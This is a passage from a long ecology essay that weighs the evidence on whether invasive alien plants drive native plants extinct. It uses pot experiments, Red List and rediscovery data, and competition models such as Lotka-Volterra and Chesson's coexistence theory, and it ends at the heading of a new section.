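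Manzo and colleagues grew the native in three-litre pots in Göttingen, Germany, either alone, with a second plant of its own species, or with the American species. In both 2022 and 2023, the native's dry weight was about 70 percent lower beside the American species than when it grew alone. Beside another native plant, it was 35 percent lower in the first year and 31 percent lower in the second. The American species also germinated sooner, after 7.6 days on average compared with 10.1 for the native, which let it grow taller than the native from the start.

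The results for seed are less clear, and seed matters more to an annual plant, which has to replace itself every year. The table gives the reduction in the number of burs compared with native plants growing alone:

| Neighbour in the pot | 2022 (very dry summer) | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American species | 32 percent | 52 percent |
| Own species | 20 percent | 58 percent |

In 2023 the native produced slightly fewer burs beside a neighbour of its own species than beside the invader, but Manzo and colleagues report no significant difference in either year. The invader clearly stunts the native, but the experiment does not establish that it reduces the native's seed crop more than crowding by its own species would.

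Manzo and colleagues also tested whether the American plant poisons the native one by watering seedlings of both species with an extract of the American plant's leaves. The extract reduced the leaf area of both by about 60 percent. This makes poisoning a poor explanation of why one species replaced the other, unless the American seedlings avoid the worst of the damage by starting earlier.

Competition probably did not do all the damage. Both species grow on riverbanks, seashores and waste ground, where plants often stand too far apart to compete, unlike two plants in a small pot. In Central Europe the native seems to have declined before the American species arrived, as farming intensified and rough ground disappeared. Fewer flocks of sheep now move between seasonal pastures, so fewer animals carry the burs to new sites.

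But changes in farming do not easily explain the decline around the Mediterranean and in the Middle East, where waste ground is still fairly common. Interbreeding is also an unlikely cause, because the two species flower at different times. Manzo and colleagues conclude that competition could have contributed to the decline, which seems right. The native is not extinct, though, as they collected burs from a wild population in the Czech Republic in the summer of 2022.

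### Plants with very small ranges

Plants that grow only on Tahiti are more likely victims than a widespread herb like the cocklebur, because miconia's shade could plausibly reach the entire range of some of them. But the evidence for an extinction there is still only the single question mark in Meyer and Florence's table, and the rediscovery of *Atractocarpus tahitensis* shows that a missing plant may still survive.

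On Mauritius, strawberry guava (*Psidium cattleianum*), a small fruit tree, has invaded the native forest. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists it with red cinchona in the Galápagos Islands as an example of a harmful alien plant, but describes predators as more dangerous than competitors. The effects of such forest invaders may be reversible if people act in time. Peh and Bird cite research on a tropical island where native butterflies recovered after people controlled the invasive plants in its wet forests, and they describe local losses in invaded European and tropical forests as usually reversible or limited in extent. However, weeding cannot help a native plant that has no seeds left nearby. Recovery after weeding is better evidence that alien plants caused the losses than a survey of invaded forest is, because weeding removes the alien plants while the goats, rats and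 climate stay much the same.

A more recent concern is *Kalanchoe × houghtonii*, a succulent of hybrid origin that has spread onto Mediterranean sea cliffs. *The impact of the invasive Kalanchoe × houghtonii on vegetated sea cliffs* (2026) examines its effect on cliffs that are home to endemic sea lavenders (*Limonium*). Endemic plants on such cliffs may have little other habitat, so they are worth monitoring, but this is a case of possible future harm, not a recorded extinction.

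Other islands with many weeds have lost plants that really are extinct, or extinct in the wild, including *Ochrosia brownii* on Nuku Hiva and *Delissea sinuata* in Hawaii. Invasive plants can't clearly be blamed for either loss, because introduced grazing animals have also damaged the vegetation in both places.

### The dispute over causes

In 2004 the ecologists Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla asked whether invasive species were a major cause of extinctions. They called the general claim "too unspecific to be either accurate or useful" (quoted in Downey and Richardson). Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou replied a year later. They re-examined the causes of each extinction in the data, and the share linked to invasive species rose from 2 percent to 25 percent, according to Peh and Bird.

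Many ecologists regard this reply, *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, as a refutation. It was a strong one for animals, but it left the doubts about plants largely unanswered. According to Manzo and colleagues, most of the plant studies that Gurevitch and Padilla reviewed did treat competition and habitat change by alien plants as the main threats behind declines in native species. But these were mostly researchers' beliefs about why surviving populations were shrinking, not demonstrations that an invader had driven a species extinct.

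Invasive plants and declining natives often grow together in damaged places, such as the goat-grazed slopes of the Marquesas, so a survey of the present vegetation cannot show whether the invasion or the decline came first.

Peh and Bird propose using structural equation models to separate such causes. A researcher first draws an arrow for each suspected effect, for example from goats to bare soil, from bare soil to alien grass, and from both goats and grass to fewer native seedlings. Each arrow becomes a term in an equation, and the researcher fits the equations to measurements from many sites. The researcher can then estimate how much harm the goats do directly, how much they do by letting in the grass, and how much the grass does by itself.

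The method can rule out some diagrams, because each one predicts that certain measurements will be unrelated once others are taken into account. It cannot correct for an important cause that a diagram omits, such as a fungus that nobody looked for. Weeding some plots and fencing goats out of others would be a more direct test. Both approaches need living plants, so they suit the 160 Critically Endangered species in the Red List tally much better than the extinct ones. Botanists have followed very few populations from the arrival of an invader to the death of the last native plant, and for most extinct species, probably nobody collected the evidence needed to assign a cause.

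## How would anyone know that a plant species had gone?

Botanists have to establish that a plant species has died out before anyone can argue about why, and they often manage this only decades after the last sighting. Down To Earth's *SOE 2026 extinction tracker* includes *Diospyros angulata*, a relative of ebony, among the latest species that assessors have moved into the Red List's Extinct category, about 170 years after the tree was last recorded in the 1850s. The same update added the slender-billed curlew, a bird, about 30 years after it was last seen in Morocco in 1995.

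### Old plants without offspring

Every living Wood's cycad (*Encephalartos woodii*), a South African plant, descends from one male that botanists discovered at the end of the nineteenth century. Nobody has found a female, so the species cannot reproduce sexually, as Fräßdorf (2026) notes in *Extinct Plants*. It survives only in botanical gardens. Biologists call a species "functionally extinct" when some individuals are alive but too few remain or can breed for it to last. The botanist Jurriaan de Vos, quoted in Swiss Plant Science Web's *Alarming extinction rate in plants*, says that people can reduce a population of a thousand to one "and the thing is still not extinct".

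An invader can push a whole population towards this condition while the adults look healthy. Downey and Richardson describe three native herbs in the United States that produced fewer seeds where the alien honeysuckle *Lonicera maackii* had taken over. The herbs survived as well as before, so a botanist who counted only plants would have missed the harm.

After 26 years, surveyors at the New Zealand site that *Clematis vitalba* invaded could not find 37 percent of the herb species, 24 percent of the shrubs and small trees, 21 percent of the ferns or 9 percent of the vines. They found every tall tree species. The tall trees may tolerate *C. vitalba*, or they may simply live much longer than 26 years. Counting their seedlings would help to tell which.

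### Seeds and buried parts

Some plants disappear above ground and come back. The orchid *Epipactis albensis* can live underground for 11 years without putting up a shoot, and dormant parts of the marsh plant *Scirpus maritimus* can last up to 25 years. Seeds can last far longer, with a maximum of possibly more than 400 years according to Downey and Richardson, who name the pea and bean family among those with especially long-lived seeds.

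Searching the soil for a missing species' seeds is hard because seeds lie in patches. A botanist can dig up dozens of samples from a hillside and still miss the one spot where they are. Most surveys do not sample the soil at all.

Four centuries is an extreme, though, and even long-lived seed banks shrink quickly once adult plants stop adding new seeds. In South Africa, many native shrubland species had fewer seeds in the soil where the alien wattle *Acacia saligna* had invaded. Buried seeds therefore give a species extra time, but often much less than their maximum lifespan suggests.

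After conservationists cleared alien weeds from native forest on Mauritius, two plant species presumed extinct reappeared. Nobody had recorded either for more than 50 years. They may have regrown from buried seeds, or a few plants may have survived unnoticed among the weeds. Without the weeding, botanists would probably still think both were extinct.

### One shrub, six thresholds

Downey and Richardson's six thresholds run from a shrinking population to the death of the last individual and the last seed. A surveyor would notice few of them. Suppose, for example, that a shrub grows in three valleys on one island, with a single plant in a botanical garden. Each shrub lives for up to 70 years, and its seeds survive in the soil for up to 40. The canopy of an alien tree closes over the east valley in 1920, the middle valley in 1940 and the west valley in 1970. The adult shrubs beneath it keep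 flowering and dropping seeds, but no seedling survives.

| Year | What happens | Threshold | What a surveyor would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Seedlings stop surviving in the east valley, so deaths outrun births | 1. Decline | Flowering shrubs in all three valleys |
| 1990 | The last shrub in the east valley dies, leaving seeds | 2. Loss of living plants from a population | No shrubs in the east valley |
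| 2030 | The last seed in the east valley dies | 3. Local extinction | No shrubs in the east valley, as in 1990 |
| 2040 | The last wild shrub dies, in the west valley | 4. Loss of living plants from every population | No shrubs anywhere on the island |
| 2080 | The last wild seed dies | 5. Extinction in the wild | No shrubs anywhere on the island, as in 2040 |
| 2095 | The garden plant dies | 6. Global extinction | A death in the garden's own records |

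In the wild, a surveyor who looks only for growing plants can detect the second and fourth thresholds. Detecting the first would require counting seedlings, and the third and fifth would require soil samples. After 1970 the shrub cannot replace itself anywhere on the island, but it does not become extinct in the wild for another 110 years. In 2026, a botanist would still find adults in the west valley and correctly list the species as alive. If rangers felled the alien trees there in 2060, twenty years after the last wild shrub died, seedlings might still come up.

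### The rule for declaring a species extinct

The exhaustive surveys that IUCN requires must fit the species' life cycle and take place at suitable times of day and in suitable seasons and years. For example, *Emblingia calceoliflora*, a plant of Western Australia, appears mainly in years when enough rain follows a fire, so a careful search in an ordinary year could find nothing.

For many years IUCN used a simpler rule, which counted a species as extinct after 50 years without a record. That was too long for an annual whose seeds die quickly, since 50 years covers many of its generations. But it was too short for some other species, because a single tree may live more than 50 years and some buried seeds last several times that long.

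Assessors also have reason to hesitate before declaring a species extinct. If they do so too soon, the species may lose its legal protection and the money for looking after its last habitat, a mistake that conservationists call the "Romeo error". When a species is probably gone but nobody has searched thoroughly enough, assessors can leave it in the Critically Endangered category and add the tag "Possibly Extinct". A tally that uses only the Extinct category leaves these species out. Counting them gives a plausible upper estimate of recent extinctions, according to IUCN's *Status category summary by major taxonomic group (animals)* (2016).

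### Two declarations in the Azores

Botanists recently applied the rule in the Azores, nine Portuguese islands in the Atlantic. In *Red listing the flora of the Green Islands reveals high extinction risk*, Roxo, Silva and colleagues (2026) assessed all 94 plant species and subspecies that grow only on these islands. Only 33 of them already had a Red List assessment. The team assembled about 10,600 records from herbarium specimens, early naturalists' accounts and recent fieldwork, and three specialists in the islands' plants reviewed each draft assessment.

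The team classed two plants as Extinct. One is a vetch, *Vicia dennesiana*, last seen in cultivation in the nineteenth century. The other is *Armeria maritima* subsp. *azorica*, a kind of thrift last seen in 1974 at Velas, on the island of São Jorge. Botanists had searched every recorded site of either plant in several campaigns over several years. The team also knew of no botanical garden or seed bank that held either one, so they chose Extinct over Extinct in the Wild.

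This careful judgement is probably correct, but it rests on failed searches and a lack of material in collections. Living seeds could remain in the soil. The vetch belongs to the pea and bean family, and far less time has passed since its last record than the longest a seed is known to have survived. Roxo and colleagues link the losses to the combined pressures people have put on the islands, and do not blame a particular invader.

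Twelve of the 94 plants were classed as Data Deficient, mostly because botanists cannot reliably tell them from their relatives. Six are grasses of the genus *Agrostis*, and if one died out, it could be a long time before anyone noticed. An earlier, tentative assessment of 72 Azorean plants had listed one as Extinct and five as Data Deficient. *Systematic revision of Platanthera in the Azorean archipelago*, a study of the islands' butterfly orchids, called the Data Deficient count a serious underestimate and found that the assessment's figures for the numbers and distribution of two orchids were badly wrong. The thrift was formally declared extinct 52 years after its last sighting, in a flora of only about 300 native species and subspecies. Such declarations are likely to take longer in larger tropical floras.

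### How many plants have assessors looked at?

Most plant species have never had a global assessment. Roxo and colleagues report that the Red List covers 74,700 plant species, or 18 percent of those known, leaving about 340,000 unassessed. Mongabay's commentary *Too many African plants fall into the IUCN's 'Not Evaluated' trap* (2026) gives the same percentage for vascular plants alone, with 62,666 assessed out of about 350,000. It adds that the gap is wider in Africa and that some assessments are decades old. By contrast, assessors had already covered every described mammal (5,567 species) and bird (11,121) by 2016 (IUCN 2016).

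Trees are overrepresented among the plants that have been assessed. BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) announced in December that the list had passed 50,000 tree species. Trees make up roughly two-thirds of the plants on the list, and fewer than one in ten of the other known plants have been assessed. At the New Zealand site, herbs disappeared most often and tall trees not at all, so the Red List may have the poorest coverage of the kinds of plant that invaders remove first.

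Other plants die out before they have a name. A 2026 report from the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, estimates that more than 100,000 plant species are still unknown to science, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Specimens of *Vepris bali*, from a cloud forest in Cameroon, lay in Kew's herbarium for 67 years before botanists recognized it as a new species in 2018. By then farmers had cleared the forest where it grew. Downey and Richardson add that invaders may eliminate the most sensitive native plants before anyone begins a study. The surviving native plants would then look tougher than the original flora was.

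### Lost and found again

The record also contains errors in the other direction, because botanists keep finding plants that they had declared extinct. In 2019 Aelys Humphreys and colleagues published a list that botanists at Kew had been building for three decades, covering every seed plant that anyone had reported as extinct since 1753. The reports referred to 1,234 species that botanists still recognize or had since merged with others:

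| What became of the species reported extinct | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still presumed extinct, at least in the wild | 571 | 46 percent |
| Found alive again | 431 | 35 percent |
| Turned out to belong to another species | 232 | 19 percent |

Fewer than half of the reported extinctions had therefore held up. Arnold Arboretum's *Gradations of Extinction* notes that 195 of the 571 species were extinct only in the wild, which leaves 376 that were extinct altogether. Over the preceding thirty years, botanists had rediscovered about 16 species a year.

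Rediscoveries were more common among annuals and among plants that grow in several regions. On oceanic islands, botanists had rediscovered only about 9 percent of the missing plants. Reports of extinction are therefore most reliable for trees and shrubs with small island ranges, which are also among the plants most at risk from an invader such as miconia. A missing widespread weed, such as the native cocklebur in Italy, is much more likely to turn up again.

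Later work has changed the list in both directions. *Extinct plants of North America north of Mexico* (Knapp and colleagues, 2019), a reply, praised the effort but objected that it had missed many extinctions and many rediscoveries in the United States and Canada. By December 2023 a successor to the list had grown to 962 plants, including those extinct only in the wild. Much of this increase of nearly 400 species in four years probably came from botanists working through national lists and studies of particular plant groups, rather than from new extinctions.

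The Red List is much shorter. In May 2026 it classed 141 plant species as Extinct and 47 as Extinct in the Wild, by Fräßdorf's count. It is also slow to remove species that botanists have rediscovered. Of the nine European plants it lists as extinct, botanists found *Astragalus nitidiflorus* in Spain in 2003 and *Ornithogalum visianicum* in Croatia in 2016, and they have merged two others with living species, which leaves five.

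These figures give a rough idea of how many extinctions linked to alien plants the Red List might be missing. Downey and Richardson found five extinct plants for which the 2015 edition listed alien plants among the causes. The successor list is about five times as long as the Red List, so if alien plants contributed to the same share of extinctions on both, the total would be around 25. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the extra species differ from those on the Red List, and it leaves out unrecorded extinctions. Even so, correcting for the known gaps gives dozens of cases rather than thousands, and in most of them alien plants would be one cause among several.

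### What well-studied floras can settle

Poor records are probably not the main reason for the low count, because botanists have studied New Zealand's flora closely and still recorded few extinctions. The Red List now has six extinct plants from New Zealand, according to Fräßdorf. That is twice the number in the 2002 tally, but only about 0.3 percent of the native flora. Botanists would have to have missed more than 900 extinctions for the country's plants to have done as badly as its land birds.

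Botanists sometimes find many extinctions when they look hard. Fräßdorf counts 46 Hawaiian plants that the Red List classes as extinct. Goats, pigs and cattle did much of the damage in Hawaii, so the number is poor evidence about competition, but it shows that botanists can detect it when many island plants die out. The short New Zealand list is therefore evidence that few of the country's plants have died out since botanists began recording them. It is weaker evidence about the centuries before that, when people burned much of the forest.

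Good records help much less with extinctions that have not happened yet. Few studies of invasions have lasted more than 50 years. A complete survey of New Zealand would show which plant species are still alive, but not which can still replace their old plants with young ones. On the imagined island, even the best botanists would record no extinction in 2026, although no seedling had survived since 1970.

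## Why do invaders so rarely exclude natives completely?

A native plant can lose most of its ground to an invader without ever dying out. As natives become scarce, they stop crowding one another, and the survivors may live on whatever the invader uses poorly, such as deep soil water or thin, stony ground. Ecologists therefore test whether a few native plants can increase in number among established invaders. If they can, the native species persists; if not, the invader eventually excludes it, although the last plants may not die for centuries.

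### The test for a rare native

The usual starting point is a pair of equations named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let N be the number of native plants in a place and I the number of invaders:

dN/dt = rN(1 − sN − aI)

dI/dt = qI(1 − tI − bN)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. With plenty of room and no competitors, the native grows at rate r and the invader at rate q. Each native plant slows the native's growth by s, and each invader slows it by a. Each invader slows the invader's growth by t, and each native slows it by b.

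When the invader has taken over and only a few natives remain, N is close to zero, so the terms sN and bN hardly matter. The invader stops growing when 1 − tI = 0, which means I = 1/t. Substituting this into the native's equation gives a growth rate, per native plant, of r(1 − a/t), which is positive if a is smaller than t. The native therefore persists if the invader limits its own growth more than the native's.

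By the same reasoning, the invader can establish among natives if b is smaller than s. If both conditions hold, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, so the two coexist. If neither holds, whichever species becomes abundant first excludes the other.

Predicting whether an invader will exclude a native requires measuring the invader's effect on itself as well as on the native. The pot experiment on Italian cockleburs showed that the American species stunts the native one, but the long-term outcome also depends on how strongly the American plants limit one another.

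### A small change in competition, a different fate

If s and t are both 1, N and I are fractions of the population each species would reach alone. Suppose the invader's effect on the native, a, is 0.8, and the native's effect on the invader, b, is 0.5. Both are below 1, so the species coexist. The populations stop changing when N + 0.8I = 1 and I + 0.5N = 1, which gives N = 1/3 and I = 5/6. The native has lost two-thirds of its plants, but the remaining third will persist indefinitely.

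If the invader's effect rises to 1.02, the native can no longer recover when rare. With a growth rate r of 0.5 a year, its population changes by 0.5 × (1 − 1.02) = −0.01, a loss of about 1 percent a year. The table shows other values, with everything else held constant:

| Invader's effect on the native | Native's yearly growth when rare | What happens to the native |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25 percent | Settles at 67 percent of its former abundance |
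| 0.8 | +10 percent | Settles at 33 percent |
| 0.95 | +2.5 percent | Settles at 10 percent |
| 0.99 | +0.5 percent | Settles at 2 percent |
| 1.02 | −1 percent | Takes over 1,100 years to fall from 100,000 plants to one |
| 1.2 | −10 percent | Takes about 115 years to fall from 100,000 plants to one |

These times apply once the invader dominates and the native is already sparse. Suppose there were 10 million native plants before the invasion, the invader's effect is 1.02, and both species have the same growth rate. The native falls to 100,000 plants in roughly two centuries. This early decline is faster because the natives are still crowding one another as well. The last 100,000 plants take more than a millennium to disappear.

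A botanist would struggle to tell a native that will persist from one that will eventually die out. After a century under a dominant invader, a native facing an effect of 0.99 would persist at roughly 5 percent of its former abundance, while one facing 1.02 would be at roughly 2 percent and on its way to extinction. Both would look like rare plants in decline.

These numbers depend on strong simplifying assumptions. The equations assume that only two species compete, that every plant competes equally with every other, and that soil and weather never change. They do not distinguish seedlings from old trees, and they leave out chance, which matters most when few plants remain. A single drought or landslide could kill the last fifty plants centuries before the calculated population falls to one. The equations also leave out invaders that transform the habitat, for instance by making fires more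 frequent.

### Niche differences and fitness differences

The ecologist Peter Chesson restated the test using two quantities that can be compared across very different species. The niche difference is how much more each species limits its own kind than the other. Plants that draw water from different depths have a niche difference because each mostly drains the layer its own kind needs. The fitness difference is the average competitive advantage one species has over the other, whichever of them is rare. A plant that escapes its insect pests, for example, gains such an advantage.

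In the two-species equations, the overlap between niches is ρ = √(ab/st), and the niche difference is 1 − ρ. The invader's fitness relative to the native's is f = √(as/bt). The species coexist if

ρ < f < 1/ρ.

The invader fails to establish if f is below ρ and excludes the native if f is above 1/ρ. In the example with an effect of 0.8, ρ is 0.63 and f is 1.26. The invader is the better competitor, but the native persists because f would have to exceed 1.58 to exclude it. When the effect rises to 1.02, f increases to 1.43 and the limit falls to 1.40, so the invader excludes the native. Because a single change in the invader can alter both f and ρ, ecologists can't always treat them as separate causes.

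MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine (2009), in *Plant invasions and the niche*, used Chesson's theory to sort invasions into four outcomes:

| Invader's average competitive ability | Niche difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the natives' | Too small to make up for it | The invader dies out |
| Lower than the natives' | Large enough to make up for it | Both persist |
| Higher than the natives' | Large enough to protect the natives | Both persist |
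| Higher than the natives' | Too small to protect the natives | The invader excludes the natives |

A niche difference helps an invader establish, but it also helps the natives survive afterwards. An invader that depends on an unused resource to establish is unlikely to do much damage. Invaders are dangerous when they need the same resources as the natives and are much better at getting them.

Invaders usually differ from natives in some ways that favour coexistence and others that harm the natives. For example, invasive plants that take nitrogen from the air use a supply that most of their neighbours can't, which by itself should favour coexistence. But the extra nitrogen also lets them grow tall and shade the natives, and MacDougall and colleagues attribute much of the damage these plants do to this shading.

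Few naturalized species do much harm, so MacDougall and colleagues infer that niche differences between invaders and natives are usually large enough for coexistence. This is plausible for the many aliens that remain scarce. It is less certain for the dominant ones, because slow exclusion takes longer than most invasions have lasted. A native that is still present after a century may be able to coexist with the invader, or the invader may be slowly excluding it.

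### Soils, stored seeds and refuges

An invader's effect varies across a real hillside. It might be 1.2 on deep soil and 0.7 on a rocky ridge, in which case the native disappears from the deep soil but survives on the ridge. This is why Downey and Richardson required an invader's harm to cover a native's entire range.

California's serpentine grasslands, which grow on nutrient-poor soils, are a refuge of this kind. Seabloom, Borer and colleagues (2003), in *Competition, seed limitation, disturbance, and reestablishment of California native annual forbs*, seeded, burned and mowed plots there over five years. Native wildflowers were less abundant and less varied where the soil was more fertile, but a single sowing increased their numbers even among dense exotic plants. The natives were missing from some ground partly because their seeds had not reached it, not only because invaders had made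 it unlivable.

A refuge can also supply seeds to the invaded land around it. If 1,000 native plants on invaded ground would otherwise decline by 1 percent a year, ten new plants a year from seeds that blow in will keep the number steady. Refuges can become too small or too isolated to do this. According to Live Science, the ecologist Benjamin Gilbert and his colleagues warned that a few native plant species squeezed into shrinking habitat could die out within a few hundred years.

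Just as refuges protect a native in some places, buried seeds protect it through years when it cannot reproduce. An annual might be able to reproduce only in the one year out of five when drought kills most of the invaders. If all its seeds sprout every year, the first bad year wipes it out. But if a fifth of the seeds sprout each year and 95 percent of the rest survive in the soil, the seed bank shrinks to 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 percent of its size in a bad year. In a good year, if each sprouting seed produces 20 new ones, the seed bank grows to 0.2 × 20 + 0.76 = 4.76 times its size. Over four bad years and one good one, it grows by about 60 percent, so the native persists even though it cannot reproduce in most years.

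Long-lived adults, like seeds, can carry a native population through bad years. Purple needlegrass (*Nassella pulchra*), a perennial native to California, grows among annual grasses from overseas. In *Coexistence and interference between a native perennial grass and non-native annual grasses*, Hamilton, Holzapfel and Mahall found that the annuals hampered it at every stage of its life. But drought killed more seedlings of the annuals than of the perennial, which may help the native persist in a climate with frequent dry years. If good years stop coming, though, seeds and long-lived adults only delay a native's disappearance.

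### Why predators are more dangerous

If predators eat only one kind of prey, some starve as it becomes scarce, and the surviving prey may recover. Rats and cats on islands usually have other food, such as seeds, rabbits or seabirds, so their numbers stay high while a rare prey species declines.

The victim's growth rate when rare is r − kP, where r is its growth rate without predators, P is the number of predators and k is the rate at which each one kills. If a bird population could grow at a rate of 0.5 a year but the predators together kill at a rate of 0.7, it declines at a rate of 0.2 a year and falls from 100,000 birds to one in about 58 years. This rate of decline stays the same as the birds become rarer. Some predators switch to more common prey, which gives a rare victim relief, but others keep killing it whenever they find it. Goats can destroy a rare shrub in the same way while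 living mainly on grass.

An invasive plant keeps competing with a native that has become rare, because it lives on light, water and nutrients, not on the native. But it usually leaves established adults alive, and it harms only the plants within reach of its roots, shade or chemicals. A predator, by contrast, can move to the patches where its prey remains. "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives," the ecologist Dov Sax told The New York Times in 2008. He and Steven Gaines blamed predators for four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to invasive species.

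In *Biotic Globalization*, the ecologist Mark Davis (2003) argued from theory and data that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction. He judged it less dangerous than habitat loss or than species that feed on or infect others. He applied this conclusion to the whole world, to groups of communities linked by dispersal, and even to most single communities. The argument about refuges supports his global claim well, but it is weaker support for his claim about single communities, which may have no refuge.

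### Tests in California grassland

Annual grasses from the Mediterranean now dominate much of California's grassland, and ecologists think native perennial bunchgrasses survive at only a fraction of their former abundance. The annuals may have taken over because they are better competitors, but settlers also brought livestock and grazed the land heavily. *California annual grass invaders* (HilleRisLambers, Yelenik and colleagues, 2010) points out that exotic plants may dominate because they tolerate such disturbance better, which would make them "passengers" of the change rather than its "drivers".

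In *Invasion, competitive dominance, and resource use by exotic and native California grassland species*, Seabloom, Harpole and colleagues (2003) tested the natives' competitive ability by adding seeds. The native perennials needed lower levels of resources than the exotic annuals, and once sown they markedly reduced the annuals' abundance. The exotic grasses could also increase in plots where natives dominated. MacDougall and colleagues concluded that the two groups can coexist, since each could increase among the other.

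However, an increase over the few years of an experiment may not last. In *Controls over native perennial grass exclusion and persistence in California grasslands invaded by annuals*, Mordecai and colleagues (2015) put measurements from several field experiments into a population model to predict the long-term result. The model predicted with little uncertainty that the annuals would persist. On average, it predicted that they would exclude the perennials, but the most likely range of predictions also included coexistence. The result depended heavily on the survival of adult perennial bunchgrasses, and their summer survival was one of the least certain measurements.

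Other tests also favour the exotics. When Hamilton and colleagues removed large needlegrass plants, the annuals around them grew no more per unit of area, so the established natives had not been holding the annuals back. According to Stanford News' *Knowing how invasive grasses compete could help preserve native grasslands*, researchers planted two native and three invasive grasses together in the foothills near the campus and used a computer model to project the results forward. The invasive grasses generally outcompeted the natives, and the first invaders to arrive tended to dominate.

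The California evidence shows that a native can be scarce for reasons other than weak competitive ability, and that small uncertainties in survival can change a forecast from coexistence to exclusion. Both results fit the worked example, where the difference between 0.99 and 1.02 determines the outcome. The evidence therefore doesn't show that competition is harmless to natives.

The strength of competition can also change after an invader arrives. Canadian horseweed (*Erigeron canadensis*) is native to North and Central America and has spread across Europe and Asia. Mongabay's *Invaders get better at competition in introduced ranges* (2026) describes a glasshouse experiment with plants from 100 native and 165 non-native populations. The researchers grew them alone, beside their own species and beside other species, both with enough water and in drought. Plants from the non-native populations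 had 19.2 percent higher competitive ability than those from native populations. They suppressed other species 38 percent more strongly and tolerated competition from them 28.4 percent better, but had no such advantage against their own species.

This combination is worrying because a native's survival depends on how the invader's effect on the native compares with its effect on itself. If an effect of 0.8 rose by 38 percent while self-limitation stayed the same, it would reach 1.10, and the native in the worked example would decline by about 5 percent a year. A native that coexists with an invader at first might therefore not do so later. The glasshouse percentages don't convert directly into the coefficients of the equations, and plants in the field face pests, varied soils and many neighbours at once. Still, the increase seems to have evolved independently in two of the four genetic groups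 of horseweed, so it may not be a fluke of one lineage.

### Invaders that escape a trade-off

Many plants seem to coexist because no species is good at everything. A plant that puts its energy into roots and leaves that shade its neighbors has less left for seeds. It outcompetes other plants wherever it arrives but reaches new gaps slowly, which leaves room for weaker competitors that spread faster. A new species that faces the same trade-off should be able to join them without eliminating any.

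Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018) argue in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* that people can free an introduced plant from this trade-off. Gardeners, foresters and farmers supply its seed year after year, even if it would spread slowly by itself. The plant may also have left its pests and diseases behind. The paper cites a survey of 473 European plants naturalized in the United States, where the average species had 84 percent fewer kinds of fungi and 24 percent fewer viruses than at home.

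Their model follows the share of sites that each species occupies. With only a strong competitor and one weaker native, it reduces to two equations:

dp/dt = (cp + h)(1 − p) − mp

dn/dt = kn(1 − p − n) − mn − (cp + h)n

Here p is the strong competitor's share of the sites and n is the native's. The strong competitor colonizes sites at rate c and the native at rate k, and m is the death rate. Seed from people's plantings arrives at rate h. The strong competitor can take any site it doesn't hold, including the native's, while the native can take only empty ones.

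Let the death rate be 0.05 and the strong competitor's colonization rate, c, be 0.1. Without extra seed, the strong competitor fills half the sites, and the native survives if its colonization rate is above 0.2. A native with a rate of 0.3 holds a sixth of the sites. Now suppose nearby plantings of the strong competitor supply enough seed to colonize 5 percent of an empty plot in each unit of time. The strong competitor spreads to 71 percent of the sites, and the native dies out because it would now need a colonization rate of 0.58 to survive.

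Catford and colleagues ran the full model on 250 imaginary communities of 20 species each. In every run, they chose one species that had coexisted with the rest and gave it extra seed or a lower death rate. In one community, they gave extra seed to the tenth-best competitor. It eliminated three of the ten weaker species at a supply of 0.025, five at 0.05 and seven at 0.1. The weaker species whose colonization rates were closest to the invader's suffered most. Temporary seed supplies reduced the natives only for a time, though a long period of low numbers could expose them to other dangers. Extra disturbance, which raised every species' death rate, generally increased the number of extinctions.

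These results show that competition can cause extinctions under plausible conditions, but not how often it does. Catford and colleagues had to search 500 million random combinations to find their 250 stable communities, so coexistence in the model is delicate. Real communities, which also differ in soils, seasons and rooting depth, may be harder to disrupt. A few plants seem to fit the theory. In Florida, stormwater carries seed of the ornamental Mexican petunia (*Ruellia simplex*) from gardens into floodplain forests, where it forms pure stands that displace natives. But most alien plants never receive such a lasting supply of seed. Where they do, Catford and colleagues expect the losses to be local and to take tens to hundreds of generations.

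### Invaders that resemble the natives

Exclusion should also be more likely when two species have very similar needs, because little niche difference protects the weaker one, which may be the newcomer. Fargione, Brown and Tilman (2003) added species to prairie plots and found that the resident plants most strongly inhibited newcomers that used resources in a similar way (*Community assembly and invasion*). Botany One's *Fighting for resources* describes a native wildflower that excludes a closely related introduced one. In California's grasslands, however, exotic perennial grasses have invaded successfully although they closely resemble the natives in growth form, lifespan and summer activity (*Not novel, just better*).

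Pouteau, van Kleunen and Strasberg (2023) looked for the effect worldwide in *Closely related aliens lead to greater extinction risk*, using evolutionary relatedness as a rough measure of similarity. They paired 558 native seed plants from the Red List with the 285 alien plants that assessors had named as threats to them, which gave 1,407 pairs. They then measured how far apart the two species in each pair were on the evolutionary tree. Natives with closer alien relatives tended to be in higher categories of extinction risk.

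The pattern held on oceanic islands, which have never been joined to a continent, but not on continents or on islands that were once part of one. One possible reason is that plants on remote islands evolved with few competitors and are poor at competing. The evidence for the difference is not strong, because the result for oceanic islands only just passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.041), and Hawaii, which supplied half of all the threatened natives, showed no pattern by itself. However, the relationship became clearer when Pouteau and colleagues left out species that assessors had listed because of their small ranges.

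Pouteau and colleagues argue that if other changes were doing the harm and alien plants merely accompanied them, the aliens' relatedness to the threatened natives should be random. This is a reasonable argument that the aliens do some of the harm, but it doesn't show that they do it by taking resources. Related plants can also share diseases, compete for the same pollinators or reduce each other's seed set when pollen moves between them. About 90 percent of the natives faced other threats too. Godoy and colleagues (2014) also caution that relatedness doesn't measure niche difference alone, because distant relatives may also differ more in fitness, which favours exclusion.

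Only three of the 558 natives were extinct or extinct in the wild, and each had grown on a single island. Assessors linked the loss of *Abutilon pitcairnense* from the wild on Pitcairn to lantana and rose apple. They linked the loss of *Melicope macropus* on the Hawaiian island of Kauai to a ginger, a kalanchoe and two brambles, and that of *Logania depressa* on New Zealand's North Island to a hawkweed. None of the seven invaders belongs to the same plant family as the native it may have helped to eliminate. Invasion by close relatives therefore does not account for these three losses, though it may raise the risk to island plants.

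## Are many native plants already committed to extinction?

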